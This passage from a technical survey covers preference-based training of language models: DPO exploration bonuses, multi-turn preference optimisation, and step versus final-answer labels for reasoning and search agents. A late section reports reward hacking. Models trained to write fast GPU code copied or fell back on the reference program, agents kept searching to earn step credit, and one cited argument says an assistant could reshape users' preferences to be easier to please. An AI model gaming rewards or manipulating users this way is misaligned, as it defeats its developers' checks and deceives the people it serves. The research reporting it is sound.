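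where V* includes the penalty for leaving the starting model. This is the advantage, which Jia and colleagues found to be a correct step reward. As with totals, the true reward of each token stays undetermined, and DPO learns one of the many sets of token rewards that lead to the same best policy. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, searching among several continuations for a high-probability answer improved the results of a DPO model, which suggests that its token scores carry useful information.

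The DPO loss depends only on the relative likelihood of the two answers, so training can reduce the loss while making both answers less likely, as long as the worse one's likelihood falls further. Mei and colleagues cite earlier work that observed this problem and added a term to the loss to keep preferred answers likely.

DPO can also use new data collected during training. In online DPO, the current model writes two answers, a labeler compares them, and the model trains again on the data with this comparison added.

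### Do UCBVI-type algorithms train deployed models?

Deployed language models are almost certainly not trained with UCBVI or its variants. None of the papers on exploration covered below mentions one that was, and descriptions of common practice name other methods. In 2025, *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* listed PPO and online DPO among the most popular techniques and pointed out that neither has any mechanism for seeking out new kinds of answers. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) write in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most training on human feedback still uses comparisons collected in advance. Both are researchers' accounts of the field rather than disclosures about particular products.

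UCBVI is also poorly suited to text. Visit counts are as useless for long texts as for camera images, and there are far too many states for a planning pass. Confidence intervals for a neural network can't replace the counts either because, as Mei and colleagues note, nobody has a reliable way to construct them for a network the size of a language model.

Training a language model also requires less exploration, because the starting model already writes good answers some of the time. If one answer in 50 is excellent, a few hundred samples will contain several, and training can make them more common. Exploration matters when good answers are so rare that the model never produces one by chance.

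Xie, Foster and colleagues prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) that online DPO can fail in this case even with only two possible answers. If the starting model gives the better answer a tiny probability, online DPO may never try it. For β = 0.01, their theorem shows that online DPO can run for about 134,000 rounds with every model it produces still at least 1/8 below the best. The probability of this doesn't shrink as β gets smaller. The number of rounds grows exponentially as β falls, and developers need a small β to move far from the starting model.

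### Optimism in one extra term

Xie and colleagues' remedy, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round, the current model writes one answer and the starting model writes another, ỹ. After a comparison, the learner chooses the π that minimises

α Σ log π(ỹ | x) + (DPO loss on all comparisons so far).

The new term makes the starting model's answers less likely. Since probabilities add up to 1, other answers must become more likely.

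To see why this is optimism, suppose raters have compared only answers A and B from the table above and found them equally good. C's reward could be 0, in which case the best policy is the starting model, or 1, in which case the best policy picks C 45% of the time. Both policies fit the comparisons perfectly. Averaged over the starting model's answers, log π is −0.94 for the first policy and −1.24 for the second, so XPO chooses the second and tries C. If C is poor, the next comparisons will show it.

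The same reasoning works in general because, for the best policy, β log(π/π_ref) equals the reward minus the value of the prompt. If the rewards of the starting model's answers are fixed, a policy that gives those answers lower probabilities implies a higher value for the prompt. XPO therefore picks the most optimistic policy that fits the data, much as the algorithm for deterministic transitions picked the most optimistic value function.

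Suppose an answer's total reward lies between 0 and R, and write V for a limit on how far the allowed policies may move from the starting model. Leaving out constants and logarithms, XPO's loss after T rounds is at most

(V + R) · e^(2R) · √( C_cov · d / T ),

where d is the logarithm of the number of candidate policies and C_cov is the coverability of whole answers. The bound doesn't require the starting model to cover good answers. It does require coverability to be moderate, which depends on which policies the learner considers. The exponential factor arises for the same reason as κ, the curvature constant for nearly certain labels. With R = 5, it multiplies the number of comparisons by e²⁰, or about 500 million.

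The theorem also assumes that the learner can find the best π in each round. The extra term makes the objective non-convex, so gradient descent may stop at a suboptimal solution. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* separates the data needed from the computation needed for a simple class of models, using rewards instead of comparisons. It measures how well the starting model covers good answers by C, the largest ratio π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x).

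| Method | Labels needed | Answers the learner must generate |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | At least about C or e^(R/β), whichever is smaller | As many as the labels |
| XPO | About d²/ε², with d features | No known polynomial bound |
| SpannerSampling | Polynomial in d, 1/β and 1/ε | Polynomial in C and the number of labels |

SpannerSampling, the paper's own algorithm, finds informative answers by using extra computation during generation. The paper proves that every algorithm that learns by sampling from the model must generate at least about C or e^(R/β) answers, whichever is smaller. If training should raise an answer's probability from one in a billion to one half, C is 500 million. An exploration bonus can reduce the number of labels in this case, but the algorithm must still generate this minimum number of answers, so a strong starting model is still necessary in practice.

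### The same idea from the reward side

Value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), which Mei and colleagues published in the same month as XPO, starts with the reward model. It looks for a reward function that fits the comparisons and also promises a high value:

minimise (comparison loss of r) − α · (value of the best policy under r).

This rule follows a 1982 idea for ordinary reinforcement learning. With comparisons, it needs one correction, because adding a constant to every reward would raise the value without changing any comparison. Mei and colleagues prevent this by requiring the average reward to be zero under a fixed policy. They then use the DPO formula to write the value in terms of π, which gives almost the same extra term as in XPO.

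For a fixed set of comparisons, VPO changes the minus sign to a plus, which turns optimism into pessimism.

VPO's regret grows like √T when rewards are linear in known features, but the bound contains e^(2B + B/β), where B limits the size of the reward weights. This term is about 160,000 for B = 1 and β = 0.1. In a simulated problem with ten actions, averaged over 50 runs, a well-chosen α gave slightly more regret during the first 100 rounds and less in the long run, as expected from a learner that explores more at the start.

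### Removing the exponential factor

XPO compares every new answer with one from the starting model, so the labels become nearly certain once the new model is much better, the same problem P2R has with its fixed reference. SE-POPO, by Chen and colleagues, avoids this by repeatedly replacing the opponent with the latest trained model. It also changes the bonus to favour policies that might have a high chance of beating the current opponent instead of policies that might have a high reward. An answer that might score 20 points more than the opponent is then hardly more attractive than one that might score 5 points more, because both would win almost every time.

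If rewards span a range of R, SE-POPO changes opponents about R times, and the number of comparisons it needs grows like R⁷ instead of exponentially in R. For R = 5, R⁷ is about 78,000, while the exponential factor in XPO's bound is about 500 million. For R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million and XPO's factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The proof assumes that the chance of winning is linear in known features.

Chen and colleagues ran a simplified version because the full bonus was too slow, as it requires the model to generate new answers during every update. The part they kept lowers the probability of the opponent's answers, so it works much like XPO's extra term. They also tested how the choice of opponent affects ordinary DPO. After three rounds, the model beat the starting model 91% of the time if it had trained on pairs of its own answers, and 89% if one answer in each pair had come from the starting model.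 This result agrees with their argument about weak opponents. But Xie and colleagues had found that drawing both answers from the current model can stop XPO from exploring when β is small, so neither choice of opponent is safe in general.

### A UCB bonus on the model's own features

DEPO, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, comes closest to the bonuses in the earlier theory. It describes an answer by averaging the language model's last-layer activations over all the tokens and compressing the result to 512 numbers. For two answers whose descriptions differ by ψ, the bonus is

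b = γ √( ψᵀ M⁻¹ ψ ),

where M records past comparisons. Pacchiano and colleagues used the same measure of uncertainty to choose pairs of policies. It works for text because it needs no exact repetition. A new answer counts as familiar if its features resemble those of earlier ones.

DEPO uses this quantity differently from UCBVI. It adds b inside a logistic function in the training objective for answers it already has, and doesn't search for the most uncertain pair. It also rescales γ so that a typical bonus stays the same size throughout training, whereas UCBVI's bonus shrinks as data accumulate. In the main experiments, a typical bonus is about 0.02. Under the published formula, a bonus this small changes the strength of the exploration term's update for an answer by at most about 2%, so the bonus alone seems unlikely to make much difference.

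### Does the bonus help?

Xie and colleagues compared XPO with online DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds of training, using a program instead of human raters. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which a judge model compares chat answers. XPO's win rate was 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, against 27.3% for online DPO, and 27.2% on Arena-Hard, against 24.9%. But training the same method again with a different random seed can change these win rates by 3 or 4 points, so the gains could be due to chance.

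Chen et al. and Zhang et al. used a similar set-up with a different reward model. For each paper, the first column of results gives the win rate over the starting model on new prompts, judged by the reward model used in training. The second gives the score on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | New prompts, 2025 | AlpacaEval 2, 2025 | New prompts, 2026 | AlpacaEval 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, no bonus | 72.4% | 36.1% | 72.5 ± 0.7% | 36.1 ± 0.6% |
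| XPO | 73.0% | 38.2% | 72.9 ± 0.6% | 38.2 ± 0.7% |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 40.1% | 73.2 ± 0.5% | 40.1 ± 0.7% |
| DEPO | – | – | 74.1 ± 0.5% | 41.6 ± 0.6% |

Every method with a bonus beats the one without, and the methods rank in the same order on both measures. The differences on new prompts are about the size of the reported variation. They are larger on AlpacaEval 2, although a different judge supplied the training labels. The results for the three older methods differ by less than 0.2 points between the two papers, which is closer than one would expect from separate training runs that vary this much, so the papers probably shouldn't count as independent confirmations. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Zhang and colleagues found all four methods within 0.2 points of each other.

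Some of the gain may come from side effects such as longer answers. XPO and SE-POPO produced answers about 4% longer than online DPO did, and Chen and colleagues explain that lowering the probability of earlier answers rewards length, because longer answers have lower probabilities. Zhang and colleagues offer more direct evidence of exploration, finding that the pairs DEPO collected covered more directions of the 512-dimensional feature space than the other methods' pairs did. Their effective dimension was 81% of the maximum, compared with 73% for online DPO.

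They also trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on pairs of programs, where the preferred program was the one that passed more tests. DEPO solved 62.5% of easy problems, 18.8% of medium ones and 9.7% of hard ones, compared with 57.6%, 14.5% and 8.7% for online DPO. The improvement was smallest on the hard problems, at 1 percentage point, although exploration should matter most there because good answers are rarest.

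So far, bonuses seem to give small improvements in small research models with simulated raters. None of these experiments tests the case that motivates the theory, in which the starting model almost never writes a good answer.

### Comparing whole conversations

A conversation is harder to treat as a single choice, because the user writes part of it. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) treats each complete reply as an action. The state is the conversation so far. The next state adds the model's reply and the user's response, which the model can't control or fully predict. A rater compares two finished conversations that began with the same context.

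Rating each reply separately would be simpler, but raters can't see what a reply will lead to. When a user asks a vague question, a direct answer looks more helpful than a request for details, but the request may produce a much better conversation. Similarly, a car dealer's high opening price can look like a mistake until the negotiation ends.

DPO's formula also fails for conversations. For a single answer, the implied reward depends only on the words the model chose, but in a conversation it also depends on how the user happened to respond. If the assistant asks the same question in two conversations, and one user replies while the other leaves, a rater will prefer the conversation with the reply. DPO fits this preference using only the probabilities of the assistant's words, although part of the difference was luck. Xie and colleagues restrict XPO to deterministic transitions for this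 reason.

Lang and colleagues instead estimate Q(x, y), the chance that a conversation will be preferred to another one by the same model if the assistant gives reply y in state x, minus the penalty for leaving the starting model. The other conversation begins from the start, not from x. A reply therefore has to compete with every way the conversation could have gone, including ways that never reach x. Their algorithm, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), updates the policy by

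new π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(αη) · π(y | x)^(1−αη) · e^(η Q(x, y)),

where η is the step size and α the strength of the penalty. Replies that tend to lead to preferred conversations become more likely, while the first factor pulls the policy back towards the starting model. Since the opponent is the model itself, the comparisons stay fairly even as it improves.

MTPO needs no hidden scores. For small tables, Lang and colleagues prove that it approaches a Nash equilibrium of the game with the penalty included, and that its distance from the equilibrium shrinks like 1/t after t updates. The theorem assumes exact values of Q, so it doesn't bound the number of conversations needed to estimate them. MTPO also has no exploration bonus.

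The experiments used a simulated classroom in which a teacher model explains a topic to a student model with its own learning preferences. Google's Gemini Ultra compared the conversations. The table shows how often a variant of MTPO that mixes the current policy with the starting model during play was preferred to each alternative.

| Alternative | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
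| Starting model | 91% | 96% |
| Reward model for single replies | 72% | 93–95% |
| Reward model for whole conversations | 71% | 86% |

(The published results for one comparison differ slightly depending on which model comes first.)

In another test, the researchers labelled two possible replies by continuing the conversation after each and comparing the endings. Training on whole conversations still did better than training on these single-reply labels. Its reward-model version won 59% of the time against the corresponding single-reply version, and the MTPO variant won 63%. Lang and colleagues suggest that labels made this way become outdated as training changes how the model continues the conversation.

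The second task had a true reward, the price at which a simulated dealer sold a car. Ordinary reinforcement learning with direct access to the price averaged 58.4. MTPO was trained only on comparisons generated from prices and averaged 57.1, so replacing the price with one bit per pair lowered the average by about 2%. When both methods learned from previously collected comparisons, MTPO reached 58.6 and reinforcement learning with a reward model reached 53.2.

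Other researchers have adapted DPO to several turns. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes DMPO, a version for agents that carry out tasks over many turns, and M-DPO, which alternates between collecting new multi-turn data and training on it. Both methods keep DPO's simplicity, but any such method still has to separate what the model did well from what the user or the environment did.

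## Step labels and final-answer labels in reasoning models and agents

Someone has to judge a conversation or an essay, but a program can often check the answer to a mathematics problem or run the tests for a piece of software. In those cases, labeling the whole attempt takes almost no effort, while labeling each step still requires a person or another model. Since 2022, researchers have trained models with both kinds of label, which gives some direct evidence of how much is lost by using only one label per trajectory.

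### Grade-school mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of word problems with whole-number answers. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found a wrong step. In one solution, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct answer.

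To train on final answers alone, they had the model write 96 solutions to each problem, kept the ones with the right answer, trained on those and repeated. The alternative was to imitate complete human solutions. They also trained two reward models. The outcome model learned to predict whether the final answer would be right. The step model started from the outcome model and learned from 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, in which annotators had marked the first major mistake.

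| Training | How the answer is chosen from 96 | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then outcome model as reward | Outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
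| Human solutions, then step model as reward | Step model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Models trained on final answers got nearly as many problems right as models trained to imitate human solutions, with one to four tokens of supervision per problem instead of hundreds. But when the models trained on final answers were correct, their reasoning was wrong more often.

The two reward models performed about equally well. The outcome model's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model finds it easier to recognize a bad step than to work out the answer. Jia and colleagues point out that a model can learn to score steps without step labels. Learning from final-answer labels instead may work unusually well in mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

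The trace errors are imprecise because each comes from 200 problems and raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure, for example, is an average over raters. It falls to 7.9% if both raters must find a mistake and rises to 31.7% if one is enough. The small differences between the last four rows therefore mean little.

### Ranking answers and training a policy

A reward model can rank finished answers or supply the reward for further training. Ranking leaves the policy unchanged, so a flaw in the reward model matters only if one of the sampled answers benefits from it. Training the policy on the reward makes such answers more common, and the reward model must then score answers unlike those it was trained on.

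The best-known result in favour of step labels concerns only the ranking of solutions. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to harder problems from the MATH dataset. Their step model, built on GPT-4, estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, and lowering one step to 0.3 reduces the score to 0.25.

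When used to pick the best of many solutions, the step model chose one with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. Its lead over an outcome model grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the step model was right on 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting.

The two models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment at a smaller scale, with the large step model replacing human labelers. They trained smaller models on the same solutions, using either step labels or outcome labels. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. This held even when the large model also supplied the outcome labels, so that solutions reaching the right answer through bad reasoning no longer counted as correct.

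The step labels stopped at the first mistake, so step labels and final-answer labels gave the same information about correct solutions. The whole advantage of step labels came from knowing where the wrong solutions went wrong. Concentrating the labeling on wrong solutions that looked convincing made the step labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

Lightman and colleagues did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results don't show which kind of label produces a better policy.

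### Scoring a group of answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a prominent success in training a policy from final answers alone. DeepSeek trained the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on problems whose answers a program can check. The reward depends only on whether the answer is correct and whether the output follows a required format. This approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

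The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question and compares their rewards:

credit for an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

GRPO assigns each answer's credit to every token in it and adjusts the token probabilities as in PPO. It uses the group's mean reward as the baseline, so it doesn't need PPO's value network.

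The three-step example shows what this does. Suppose again that the correct actions are R, L and R, and that an answer gets the label 1 only if all three are right. The model writes four answers:

| Answer | Label | Credit for every step |
|---|---|---|
| RLR | 1 | +1.73 |
| LLR | 0 | −0.58 |
| RRL | 0 | −0.58 |
| LLL | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ 1.73. LLR contains only one mistake, yet its two correct actions receive the same penalty as the wrong one. Adding up the credits for each action across the group gives a more sensible result:

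| Action | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | −1.15 | +0.58 | −1.15 |
| R | +1.15 | −0.58 | +1.15 |

All three correct actions end up with more credit than the incorrect ones. The credit is wrong for many individual steps, but on average it favors correct steps because they appear more often in successful answers. If all four answers had been wrong, every credit would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

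For each update, DeepSeek sampled a group of 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 updates. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. If a model answers a question correctly 15.6% of the time, 93% of groups of 16 will contain at least one correct answer, so most such groups would have given the model something to learn from.

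### Why DeepSeek avoided step reward models

The company's researchers also tried a step reward model and give three reasons for abandoning it. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether an intermediate step is correct is hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, they write that a learned step reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the policy learns to score well without doing the task well. Retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computation and complicates the process.

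They still found step models useful for ranking answers and guiding a search, which fits the results of Lightman and colleagues. Their third reason also applies to learned models that judge only the result, which they also avoided for reasoning tasks. So it is an argument against learned judges in general and doesn't show that accurate step labels would be useless.

A comparison of PPO with GRPO provides some evidence about step credit from a learned predictor. The predictions of PPO's value network are less reliable when the model may later notice a mistake and start again. The setting λ controls how much PPO relies on these predictions. At the common value of 0.95, the final reward has a direct weight of only 0.6% in the credit for a token written 100 tokens earlier, so almost all of that credit comes from predictions. At λ = 1, each token's credit is the final reward minus the prediction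 at that point. On the MATH task, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 and nearly as well at λ = 1.

### Agents that act for dozens of turns

An agent that searches the web or repairs software may act many times before a program can check the result. In *SWE-MILE*, a method for coding agents, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded 9,600 attempts during one training run, with an average of about 47 turns each. GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, even though a failed attempt may have found the right file and fixed half the bug, and a successful one may include useless searches or edits that temporarily broke something.

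Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, add credit for single turns to the group credit. They train search agents that can make up to 60 tool calls, on questions with known answers. After each turn, a frozen copy of the starting model calculates how likely the correct answer is, given everything the agent has found. Write d for the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus a small constant. A smaller d means that the answer has become easier to predict. The credit for a turn is

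log(d before the turn / d after the turn).

Here is an invented search:

| Turn | d afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | – |
| Opens a relevant page | 2 | +0.69 |
| Repeats an earlier search | 2 | 0 |
| Opens a misleading page | 4 | −0.69 |
| Finds the key document | 1 | +1.39 |

The credits add up to log(4/1) = 1.39, however many turns the agent takes, so useless searches can't increase the total. In practice, the method also gives each turn a share of the credit from the next two turns, because a search may help only when the agent opens one of the results, but this makes the sum less exact.

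*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the agent identify which turns mattered. When its record of the search grows too long, the agent writes a summary and cites the turns that supplied important evidence. The training algorithm then compares similar turns across attempts at the same question. Cited turns in successful attempts usually get extra credit, and they get the most when the agent cites them in several successful attempts and no failed ones. Turns cited repeatedly, but only in failed attempts, get a larger penalty. Turns cited in both successful and failed attempts get no adjustment.

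Both papers report accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions with a fixed collection of documents:

| Study | Model size | Final label only | With turn credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | 4 billion parameters | 30.0% | 35.6% |
| Tao and colleagues | 30 billion | 36.4% | 42.6% |
| Yin and colleagues | 8 billion | 32.1% | 40.6% |
| Yin and colleagues | 32 billion | 36.9% | 47.0% |

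The two studies use different training data and test questions, so only comparisons within a row are fair. For Yin and colleagues, the table uses a baseline that also writes summaries. Their gains over plain GRPO, which scored 27.7% and 33.3%, are larger, but some of that gain comes from the summaries. Their test set has only 83 questions, so each question is worth 1.2 percentage points, although they averaged over three training runs.

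Assigning credit to individual turns can also make training worse. GiGPO, an earlier method, adjusts credit by comparing actions taken in matching situations. Yin and colleagues found that it scored 13.3% on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, compared with 34.3% for GRPO. Tao and colleagues' method scored 28.9% in a single run when they spread credit over too many later turns, slightly less than with final labels alone.

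For coding agents, Cui and colleagues take step credit from the tests. A second copy of the software repeats each edit and runs the tests while the agent carries on working. The state of the code gets a score of

(share of target bugs fixed) − 0.1 if anything that worked is now broken − 0.5 × (share of working tests now broken),

where each target bug corresponds to a test that failed at the start. An edit earns the change in this score, multiplied by 0.2. If an edit fixes two of four failing tests but breaks one of 100 working tests, the score rises from 0 to 0.395. Repairing the broken test adds another 0.105, so the agent gains nothing from breaking a test in order to repair it. The agent also gets a small reward for opening relevant files, which the method may identify from a reference solution. An agent that finds a valid repair elsewhere in the code would miss some of that reward.

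*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) also derives step rewards for coding agents without a learned judge, using environments that the trainer can copy partway through an attempt.

Without such intermediate signals, software repair can be very hard to learn. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes an attempt with about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. The reward was 1 if all the tests passed and 0 otherwise. The guide reports that the problem "defeated us", though the small number of tasks and the demanding environment may also have contributed to the failure.

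Assigning credit to individual turns does not remove the need for a correct final label. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) covers search agents whose answers nobody can check. Its method groups the final answers from several attempts by meaning and rewards turns that lead towards answers it considers reliable. On seven benchmarks, the method did better than others that had no checker. On average, it came close to ordinary training that used known correct answers to label only the final answer.

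### How models game each kind of label

A final label depends only on the result, so it can reward a model for cheating. *Kevin* (2025) trained models to write fast programs for graphics chips and rewarded programs that produced the right output. The smaller models often copied the reference program they were supposed to improve on, or wrote code that fell back on it when their own attempt failed. A stronger model did less of this but sometimes rewrote only the easy parts and left the slow parts unchanged. The researchers then gave no reward to any program that used the reference library's functions. They describe the cheating as frequent in the early experiments but don't give a rate.

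Group scoring can make this worse. If one answer in a group of 16 succeeds by cheating and the other 15 are honest but fail, the cheating answer gets a credit of +3.87. In a group where half the answers succeed, each success gets only +1. Cheating therefore spreads fastest on problems that the model can't yet solve, as *Kevin* also observed.

Step rewards can encourage a different kind of gaming, in which the model takes steps that earn credit without finishing the task. When Yin and colleagues removed the extra penalty for turns cited only by failed attempts, their 8-billion-parameter model learned to keep searching instead of committing to an answer. Its accuracy fell from 40.6% to 26.5%, lower than with plain GRPO. When Tao and colleagues gave too much weight to turn credit, accuracy fell from 35.6% to 31.1%, possibly because training then rewarded making the answer more predictable over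 getting it right.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned step judges bring back the weakness that checkable answers had removed. It proposes using a program to check each step according to the type of output the step should produce. Such a check is harder to fool but may cover less. For instance, it can confirm that a step returned a date, but not that the date was correct.

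Human step labels also contain errors. Lightman and colleagues accepted labelers who agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of a set of test problems, and continued to monitor quality afterwards.

Another argument for step labels is safety. Uesato and colleagues argue that an assistant trained to maximise its users' overall satisfaction could succeed by changing their preferences so that they are easier to please. If users instead rate each action separately, the assistant gets no reward for an action's later effect on their preferences. Lightman and colleagues add that step labels directly reward reasoning that people approve of. Both arguments require people to understand the steps well enough to judge them. Uesato and colleagues also warn that the written reasoning may not match the computation inside the model, in which case good step labels could improve the written reasoning without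 improving the computation.

### Which theory fits the experiments?

In the offline theory, learning without step labels takes polynomially more data if the trajectory label is the sum of the step rewards and the data cover individual steps well. It can take exponentially more if the label marks success only when every step succeeds and the data are random.

A label based on checking the final answer is closer to one that requires every step to succeed, but the starting models are far better than random. If a solution takes 30 steps and all must be right, a success rate of 15.6% corresponds to 94% accuracy per step. At 80% per step, only about one attempt in 800 would succeed, and a group of 16 attempts would contain a success about 2% of the time. Real solutions can succeed with lower accuracy per step, because a model can notice a mistake and correct it.

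DeepSeek's results with weaker models fit this account. Early tests on general models with 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. In a later test, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. For final-answer training, the starting model's ability at the task therefore seems to matter more than its size.

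The gains from turn credit so far look modest rather than exponential. With the larger model, Tao and colleagues' method did better on BrowseComp-Plus after 160 training steps than training on final labels did after 200. It therefore needed at least a fifth fewer steps to match that result, though its final accuracy was also higher.

These gains also support Jia and colleagues' suggestion that the difficulty lies more in the algorithms than in missing information. Yin and colleagues improved the results without human step labels by combining the final labels with the agent's own citations, so ordinary GRPO had not made full use of the final labels. The evidence from Tao and colleagues is weaker on this point because their turn credit uses the text of the correct answer, which contains more than one bit of information.

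If these agents were in the exponential setting, turn credit should help most where successes are rarest. Before training, Yin and colleagues' smaller model answered 3.6% of the questions correctly and the larger one 10.8%. Turn credit added 8.5 points for the smaller model and 10.1 for the larger, so the weaker model did not gain more. Two models are too few to be conclusive, and both could already answer some questions before training.
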